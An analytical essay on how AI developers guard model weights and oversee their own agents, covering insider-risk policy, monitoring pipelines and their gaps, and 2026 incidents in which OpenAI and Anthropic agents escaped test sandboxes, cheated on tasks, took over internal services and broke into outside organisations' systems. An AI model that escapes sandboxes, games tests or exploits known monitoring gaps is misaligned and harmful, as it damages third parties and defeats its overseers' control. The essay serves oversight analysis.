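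Other staff have to judge their own risk from what they can see, so the effect on them doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If they don't know what the three did wrong, they can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. The safest choice is to say less to outsiders, and perhaps to colleagues too.

This matters because employees who report problems are a policing measure. Suppose five people know that a safety test is faulty, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 83%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance of any report falls to 41%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how the dismissals affected OpenAI's staff. But even modest fear could make a report much less likely, particularly where few people understand the problem well enough to report it.

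After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager there, argued that the company's security was vulnerable. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says that raising security concerns was part of the reason, but OpenAI denies that whistleblowing led to his departure (Smith, *The Morning After*).

### Protecting secrets and protecting the public

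A firm that counts only its own losses can spend too little on controls that protect outsiders and too much on controls that harm them.

Suppose a strict rule on talking to outsiders costs a developer $1 million a year to enforce and prevents leaks that would cost it $3 million a year. The rule also discourages warnings that would have prevented $5 million a year in harm to the public. The developer adopts the rule because it gains $2 million a year, but the developer and the public together lose $3 million a year.

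The developer may even count the lost warnings as a benefit. An outside organisation that learns about a dangerous flaw may delay a product, attract regulators or help people to sue. From the company's point of view, a leak of chip designs and a warning about a faulty safety test can both be costly disclosures, and the same rule on "sensitive information" can stop both. (The law protects some warnings, but an employee may not know which.)

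Leaders are also less willing to fund controls on themselves. Executives benefit from restricting what engineers can copy or say, but a control that lets employees complain about executives, or lets a safety team delay a release, reduces the power of the people who approve its budget. Barings had a smaller version of this problem when it relied on Leeson's own managers to take away his second job.

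OpenAI's history offers some support for this. After its board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, an investigation concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of very powerful AI, complained on resigning in 2024 that the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company. OpenAI was recruiting its insider risk investigator only a few months before these departures.

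That is suggestive but far from proof, because Leike and Kokotajlo had both lost confidence in the company and OpenAI has not published what it spends on secrecy and on safety. In 2026 OpenAI also invited METR to investigate a serious failure by its own agents, and METR published a detailed report in August. This doesn't fit the pattern, since a company that cared only about its secrets would be unlikely to invite an outside investigation, although the intrusion was already public and refusing might have looked worse.

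Many controls, such as limits on who can copy the weights, benefit both the company and the public. Their interests conflict most over what employees may say, and a developer could reduce that conflict without giving up its secrets. It could tell staff in writing what they may share with outside evaluators, and have someone who doesn't report to the executives review any dismissal of a safety researcher. Neither measure would cost much money, but the second would limit the executives' power.

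## Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from its security standard

Anthropic has published more than Google or OpenAI about which insiders it tries to stop from stealing its model weights. In May 2025, it narrowed the group of insiders it had promised to guard against, eight days before announcing that it had put the protections in place.

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. Until February 2026, the policy matched safeguards to a model's abilities, using sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Most models needed only ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 security for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological or similar weapon, or that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic treated a model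 as having reached such a threshold if it couldn't rule that out.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 security aims to keep model weights "highly protected" against most attempts to steal them. The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, though an important footnote qualifies the inclusion of employees. It excludes foreign states that specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to take roughly 5–10% of its staff.

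If Anthropic had missed the standard, it would have needed temporary measures that were just as strong. Failing that, it had promised to replace the model with a weaker one or even delete the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, provided an outside yardstick in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It ranks a developer's security by the strongest attackers that the developer could probably stop:

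| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND's levels and Anthropic's have similar names but are separate scales. ASL-3 and SL3 cover similar outside attackers. But RAND also expects a developer at SL3 to stop insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 by excluding the insiders with the best access.

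### The change of 14 May 2025

Before version 2.2, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The word "or" makes the exclusion much wider, because it now covers sophisticated insiders with no link to a foreign state.

| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
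| Highly sophisticated, working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |
| Less sophisticated, working for a foreign state | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Acting alone, with access to systems that process the weights | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Acting alone, without such access | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic counts insiders as "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A new engineer with routine access would qualify, but an expert hacker in the sales department who had no such access would not. Anthropic's promise to stop insiders therefore covers only those who can't reach these systems.

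Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its log of updates. On 22 May 2025 it announced ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of danger. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft of the model's weights, and that the few employees able to steal them added little to the risk. For automated research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

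The first argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was not fully controlling the danger it considered more important. The lapse in its bioweapon filters for contractors, which The Next Web reported, began in the same month.

### How many people the exclusion covers

The day after the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Greenblatt suspected that the company had not met the old standard, since otherwise it would have had little reason to change it. But he acknowledged that it might have complied in some other way, for instance with temporary measures too costly to keep.

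Greenblatt also pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If "systems that process model weights" means any system that lets staff work with the weights directly, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff.

The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and a theft would do $500 million of damage. With 50 such people, the chance of a theft is about 0.5% a year and the expected annual loss is $2.5 million. With 1,000, the chance is about 9.5% and the expected annual loss is $48 million. A control that halved the risk for $20 million a year would be worth buying with 1,000 people but not with 50.

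The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime without also being protected against its own staff. This reasoning seems right for controls that apply after login, such as limits on copying, but is less convincing for controls that stop outsiders from logging in, such as hardware security keys.

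Greenblatt's other main objection was that thieves might take a model for commercial reasons and then let it spread, eventually reaching people who wanted weapons. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because a thief would have to offer the model widely without the company noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic might get a public website closed, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

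Even so, Greenblatt didn't think weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself, and he considered other companies' commitments worse. He was more worried about later models, because ASL-3 had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, which was very high.

The insiders excluded from the standard still need a second employee's approval to access the weights, and by February 2026 those with privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour. But Anthropic hasn't promised that these measures are enough to stop them from taking the weights.

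### A second explanation

In 2025, Anthropic said it excluded sophisticated insiders because its models did not warrant protection against them. It gave a different reason in its February 2026 risk report, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the second is about what Anthropic had managed to build, not what it needed. The 2026 statement covers insiders and state attackers together, so it is unclear how much of the missing investment concerns insiders.

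Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect the same month, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plan includes keeping its ASL-3 protections and, once AI can greatly speed up AI research, using AI to search central logs of the company's development work.

The recommendations for that stage are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to do much more catastrophic harm. The controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and security should be roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that stopped to meet them could fall behind less careful rivals. This is the pressure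 that the racing model describes. But Anthropic promises to delay its own work to meet them if it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it had put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs" but that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to exclude insiders, because RAND expects a developer to stop them at SL3.

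Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower its existing protections but weakened its commitments on future security. They had feared the new version would make Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that nobody will follow. They also note that Anthropic still largely grades "its own homework", and suggest it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier lists of required controls, including the 5–10% staffing estimate, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

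Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the change, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. But that also means the policy could never have offered much protection against a company that wanted to spend less.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change to the insider exclusion.

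The newest plans are in the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October. The company aims to have the central logs, and the AI that searches them, by 1 January 2027, and to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks its models could plausibly transform AI research as early as the beginning of 2027. If that happens, Anthropic could reach the stage for which it recommends protection against malicious insiders months before it finishes the improvements.

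### Proportionate choice or convenient standard

One interpretation of the 2025 change is that Anthropic noticed its standard was stricter than the danger required, corrected it and said so openly. Another is that Anthropic could not meet the standard in time, so it lowered it to match the security it already had.

The timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because companies often read a standard closely only when they are about to certify that they meet it. Even an honest correction would probably have come shortly before the deadline.

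The way Anthropic made the decision is a better reason for suspicion. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes to it and also decided whether the company met the standard. The board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, so several people evidently knew about the exclusion beforehand. But the two officials who would have had to report a failure to meet the standard could avoid that by proposing a change to it.

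Anthropic's later actions give some support to both interpretations. In October 2024 it had published a non-binding plan to remove "persistent, high-privilege access" to the weights. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security drive that, among other things, reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and the work lasted three months, their time cost about $38 million, not counting the delay to products.

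The drive shows that Anthropic could reduce this access further once it made the work a priority, which suggests that it could have done more in 2025. But it began the drive because it thought its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers and because its use of agents had grown, and a proportionate policy would increase spending as the danger grows.

Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

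- **An audit against the old wording.** If an auditor had found before 14 May 2025 that Anthropic already met the old standard, it would have had no need to lower it. A finding that it fell short, followed quickly by the change, would point the other way.
- **The date of the first proposal.** An internal argument for the exclusion from before anyone knew about a shortfall would support Anthropic's account.
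- **The number of people excluded.** A few dozen would fit its claim that they add little to the risk, while many hundreds would not.
- **An estimate of the cost.** Anthropic could show that covering these insiders would have cost more than the expected harm it prevented, counting harm to the public.

Without this evidence, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic adjusted the standard to match what it had built, for a model where the difference may not have mattered much. The same exclusion is harder to justify for later models. By February 2026 it applied to Claude Opus 4.6, which was considerably more capable than Opus 4, and Anthropic itself was citing a lack of investment.

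The exclusion has led to no known theft of Anthropic's weights, and so to no known loss.

### What Google and OpenAI promise

The public policies of Anthropic's competitors in 2025 were too vague to reveal a gap like the one Anthropic admits to, so its admission does not show that it guards its weights less well than they do.

| Developer | Public standard for protecting weights | Position on insiders | Main qualification |
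|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | Excludes those who have or can request access to systems that process weights | Stricter measures depend partly on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | No separate promise, though SL3 and above should cover insiders | The levels are recommendations and may depend on what others do |
| OpenAI | "High", with a stricter "Critical" level still undefined | Does not specify which attackers it should stop | OpenAI may lower it if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |

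On paper, Google DeepMind has the strongest position on insiders, because SL3 covers them. But the company only recommends that level for models with certain abilities and does not commit to reaching it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists sensible security themes, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had met them, even if one of its engineers stole the weights.

Public promises are also a poor guide to the controls a company actually has. Most of what the public knows about Google's controls, for example, comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding.

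Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of its policy showing the change, and Greenblatt gave it credit for doing so. If critics fault only the gaps that companies disclose, other developers will learn to write standards that nobody can check. A fairer comparison would require all three companies to publish the same facts, starting with how many people can access the model weights.

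## What developers monitor and disclose about their own AI agents

Outsiders have a rough idea of how many AI agents work at an AI developer, but they don't know how many people can access its model weights. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. That is more than five per employee. It is much harder to find out how well the company monitors them.

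### How much work agents do

In the October 2026 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae notes that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

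The volume of code is a reasonable measure of the burden on reviewers, because a person or an automated system has to read all of it. It is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that an earlier eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Since April, each month's usage would have cost more at customer prices than the company spent on staff, excluding pay in shares.

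Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than humans worked. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, the figure was 5.7 days.

Google's AI models wrote 75% of its new code by April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind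 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both claims can be true if AI speeds up many individual steps while people still limit the pace of the whole process.

### Why human review falls behind

An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. The 45-fold increase is per engineer, so hiring more engineers doesn't solve this. Anthropic's total staff grew from 940 to 5,300 between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and each new engineer starts more agents.

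Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's estimate that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Such a session would finish five times as fast if it never had to wait, so a manager can see the time lost waiting for people much more easily than the problems their involvement prevents.

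Anthropic has therefore automated part of the review by having a copy of Claude check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they take effect. Anthropic tested this tool on bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website and found it would have caught about a third of them in time. That is an improvement, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs. The result is weaker evidence that the tool would catch deliberate sabotage by another copy of Claude, which might share the tool's blind spots.

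### How monitoring after the fact works

Code review shows what an agent produced but not what else it did along the way, so developers also monitor its sessions, usually after they end. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the process. The developer logs the agent's actions, and a separate AI model reads the log and flags anything suspicious. A human reviewer then judges whether the flagged session is a real problem and decides how to respond, for example by stopping the agent or narrowing its permissions.

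Reviewing an agent's actions after the fact can limit the damage and prevent a repeat, but it comes too late to stop the first harmful act. Shah and Flynn (2026) describe Google DeepMind's approach in *Securing the future of AI agents*. They accept a delay for low-risk, reversible actions, but for the most dangerous actions they want a system that blocks the agent before it acts.

OpenAI gave the first detailed account of its own monitoring system in March 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that an automated reviewer checked each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and rated the severity of any problem. The reviewer had read tens of millions of sessions in five months. No session outside OpenAI's deliberate tests received the highest rating. About 1,000 sessions received a moderate rating, many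 of them from those tests.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, but 0.1% of 30 million sessions would still be 30,000. The unmonitored sessions were mostly in custom or local setups, which may carry more risk than ordinary sessions.

The figure also covered only internal coding agents, and a developer can report almost complete coverage of one kind of use and still have gaps elsewhere. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security in its research environments and extended its monitoring.

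Anthropic's system flags roughly 100,000 sessions a week, or one to two in every thousand, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Other automated steps then filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50 sessions, almost always within a week of when they took place. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged sessions and at most one in a million of all sessions. That could be enough if the filter picks out the 50 that matter, but Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, so it doesn't have strong evidence that the filter does this.

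Reviewers who rely on an AI model's summary may also defer to it. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The trial was about research decisions, and someone looking for misconduct might be more sceptical.

### What outsiders can't work out

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitoring with invented records of harmful behaviour, to see whether the automated reviewer flags them. GovAI concludes that outsiders still can't judge from the published results how well either company's monitoring works overall.

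Anthropic reports how often its automated reviewer flags the test cases, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. The missing figure matters because losses compound across the stages. For example, a developer might monitor 99% of sessions, its automated reviewer might flag 90% of the harmful ones, the later filters might keep 60% of those flags, and human reviewers might recognise 80% of the problems they see. The developer would then respond to 43% of harmful sessions. If it published just the first two figures, outsiders might think it caught 89%.

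OpenAI's main evidence is that its automated reviewer flagged every session that employees reported separately, as well as some they hadn't reported. GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious cases. For example, suppose 20 of 100 harmful sessions are obvious. If employees report those 20, and the automated reviewer flags them and 8 others, OpenAI's statement would be true, but its system would have missed 72. OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much its system misses in real use.

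GovAI asks developers to publish four figures:

| Figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use monitored, for each type of use | Over 99.9% for internal coding agents in March 2026 | Figures only for its most-used internal platform |
| Share of test cases that reach a human reviewer | No public figure | No public figure |
| Share of those that the reviewer escalates | No public figure | No public figure |
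| Time from a harmful act to its detection | Automated review within 30 minutes of a session's end | Human review almost always within a week |

GovAI also wants the test cases to resemble real attacks, since a developer could otherwise get excellent results by writing easy ones.

Google DeepMind has published less about its results. By June 2026 it had built a prototype that reviews coding agents' work and passes suspicious cases to people, and had analysed a million tasks. Shah and Flynn say the company tracks how much traffic it monitors, what share of bad behaviour it catches, and how fast it responds, but they don't give figures for any of these measures.

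Even the time to detection can mislead if it is reported without the response time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI then took another two and a half hours to stop the agent, so almost 90% of the delay came after a person was involved.

### The cost of human reviewers

Suppose a developer's agents run 1 million sessions a day, and its automated reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of them. People then have to check 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 167 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer costs $300,000 a year, the total is $6.3 million a year.

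If the developer pays for only seven reviewers, it can make up the difference in any of three ways:

| What the developer changes | With 21 reviewers | With seven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It monitors every session | It monitors a third of sessions |
| Threshold for flagging | It flags one harmless session in 1,000 | It flags one in 3,000, and misses more harmful ones |
| Delay | Reviewers finish each day's flags the same day | After a month, 20,000 flags are waiting and a new one waits two months |

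The developer could also tell reviewers to spend about three minutes on each flag instead of ten. Either way, it could still truthfully say that it monitors its agents and that people review suspicious cases. Like the clients in the Bank of Canada model, customers and investors wouldn't notice the cut unless the developer published the relevant figures.

Anthropic's actual volume is much larger than in this example. If people spent ten minutes on each of its 100,000 weekly flags, it would need about 417 reviewers, equal to 8% of its staff, at a cost of $125 million a year. Reading 50 sessions at the same speed takes one person about a day a week. (Anthropic's reviewers may well spend longer than ten minutes on each, since these are the cases that looked most serious.)

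Employing 417 reviewers could easily be a waste of money. Most flags are probably false alarms or minor, and Shah and Flynn found that most of Google's flags came from agents that misunderstood a task or were too eager to finish it. But the right amount of review is probably more than one person's day a week. At $150 an hour, reading one more flag costs $25, which is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 40,000 chance of preventing $1 million of damage.

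Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its discarded flags meet that test. The company could get a better idea quite cheaply by having two extra reviewers read a random sample of about 480 discarded flags a week, or 25,000 a year. If they found nothing serious in a year, Anthropic could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 8,000 discarded flags were serious. This would show whether the filter was regularly discarding serious cases, but it wouldn't be precise enough to show whether the flags meet the test for a $1 million loss.

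A developer could test its reviewers directly by planting harmful cases among the real ones. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of the American airport security agency, which adds images of fictitious weapons to X-ray screens to measure how often staff notice them. The researchers know of no AI developer that has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore know they haven't properly measured this part of their monitoring.

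A small team may also cope well on ordinary days but fail during an emergency. A team that reviews 50 sessions a week would need almost two years to clear a burst of 5,000 flags. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in a crisis, but doubt that this would always be enough. The harm from a slow response could fall largely on outsiders, for example when an agent acts on another organisation's systems.

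### Adler's warning in 2025

Before any of these disclosures, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler reviewed what AI companies had published and worried publicly, in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), that they left their internal use of AI largely unmonitored, even when it involved writing security code or analysing safety tests. He thought people should assume that a company couldn't see all the ways its staff used its models unless it said otherwise.

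Adler compared AI developers to biology laboratories. A car maker can test a faulty prototype on its own site without endangering pedestrians elsewhere, but a pathogen can escape from a laboratory that doesn't control its air pressure. Similarly, an AI model that helps write the security code meant to contain it could cause harm outside the company before its developer releases it.

At a minimum, Adler wanted developers to log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Adler expected them to need real-time controls soon afterwards.

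A company's silence is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't monitor, because it may prefer not to discuss its security. But what OpenAI later disclosed suggests that Adler was right to worry. Its system had been running for five months by March 2026, so OpenAI apparently went without it until around October 2025, though it may have had some other monitoring before then. As late as 2026, Anthropic had no record of what its agent did when it deleted a large number of computing jobs.

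Adler recognised that some companies might be reluctant to monitor everything, but thought they could still take useful steps in the meantime. Privacy is one likely reason, since monitoring an agent also means recording what an employee asked it to do. OpenAI partly addresses this by showing people only the sessions that its automated reviewer flags as suspicious. Logs can also be used against a company in court, and storing every team's work in one place makes it an attractive target for theft.

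Delay is a more serious concern for controls that block an agent before it acts, but stricter controls may disrupt work less than they seem to. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments, and the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers still had to postpone the work they most wanted to do, so the unused 15% understates the disruption.

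OpenAI and Anthropic have since met much of Adler's minimum request. Both now log most internal use of their agents and have an automated system read the logs. It is much less clear whether they follow up well enough, because that depends on human reviewers, and neither company has published data on how well those reviewers perform.

### Rapid growth and the case for secrecy

Developers can reply that they have built all this quickly. In little more than a year, OpenAI and Anthropic went from saying almost nothing about internal monitoring to publishing details of systems that read tens of millions of sessions. It would be unfair to expect mature statistics so soon.

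But the amount of work that needs monitoring has grown quickly too. If a company's internal use grew 250-fold, as Anthropic's did by value in eight months, and its number of reviewers grew tenfold, each reviewer would have 25 times as much use to oversee. Better automated filters can make up for some of this, but without figures for how much the filters miss, an outsider can't tell whether oversight is catching up or falling behind.

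Another objection is that publishing the details could help wrongdoers. An employee who knew which systems the company didn't monitor and how long reviews took could misuse those systems or plan to leave before a review was finished. Future AI models might learn the same details from their training data. OpenAI says it will balance openness about its research against protecting security and proprietary information.

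This is a good reason to keep some things secret, such as the exact rules for flagging a session and the location of any gaps. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the share of test cases that reach a human reviewer, because someone who knows that the share is 60% still doesn't know how to be among the other 40%. Publishing a low figure might encourage a thief, but it would also put pressure on the company to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published some figures on coverage and delay, which are arguably more useful to a thief than this share would be.

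A developer that still thought the figures too sensitive to publish could report them confidentially to the government, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, and let independent assessors check them.

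## AI agents that acted on outside systems at OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test. OpenAI had not extended its AI monitors to that test, though it monitored almost all the coding that agents did for the company. By October, Anthropic had also found that its own agents had acted on other organisations' systems and websites. It discovered one case seven months after it happened.

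### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct access to the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

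Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead, though none of these attempts improved their scores. They got out of the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in software the sandbox relied on. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers and broke in to look for them.

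OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
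| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had reported an intrusion | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert exposed the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

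Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected it largely with its own AI. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true but flatters OpenAI, because agents attacking its own research systems triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

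The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and obtained passwords and keys for several of its services. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it offers to the public, but it still had to investigate and clean up. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

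One agent altered a private code repository and proposed adding its change to the main code, but the change was never released. A harmful change to software at a company that many AI developers rely on could have spread to its users.

### What better supervision would have cost OpenAI

The sandbox was the main preventive measure, and it failed because of flaws that nobody knew about. It is easier to fault OpenAI for relying so heavily on one barrier while testing the agents' ability to break through barriers than for leaving those flaws unfixed.

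Monitoring was even weaker, because OpenAI didn't run its existing AI monitors on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it has improved those monitors with hindsight, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

If OpenAI spent $100 million a year on computing for such tests, monitoring that added 5% would cost $5 million a year. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. If 2,000 technical staff, each costing $1 million a year, lost a tenth of their time for two months, the lost time alone would have cost $33 million. Monitoring would then pay for itself if it prevented one such incident every six or seven years, without counting any harm to Hugging Face.

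This assumes that somebody would have acted on the alert, but in June somebody received one and let the test continue. That decision was defensible, because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to do things that look like hacking, and staff must expect a lot of alarming but harmless activity. Continuing was much harder to defend by 5 July, when staff knew that agents had taken over a service outside their assigned tasks. On the same invented figures, a week's pause costing $2 million would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 6% chance of preventing the incident.

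Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI also requires AI monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it has added a second, independent layer of network controls around risky work.

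### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

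The first search missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says this wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

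Anthropic already had the records it needed to find the first three incidents, much as Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads. If examining a transcript cost $1, the first search would have cost about $141,000 and the second stage of the wider search $9.2 million. That second stage found no new intrusion. Repeating the wider search every month would be hard to justify, but the first search was cheap enough to run routinely.

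Prevention would have taken even less effort. Before the tests began, an engineer could probably have checked in a few minutes whether the environment could reach the internet. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that it could. The company had trusted its partner's set-up. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese trade report, quotes Anthropic's admission that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify their sandboxes beforehand and to monitor the tests as they happen. It has also built its own system, which blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

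### Claude on real websites

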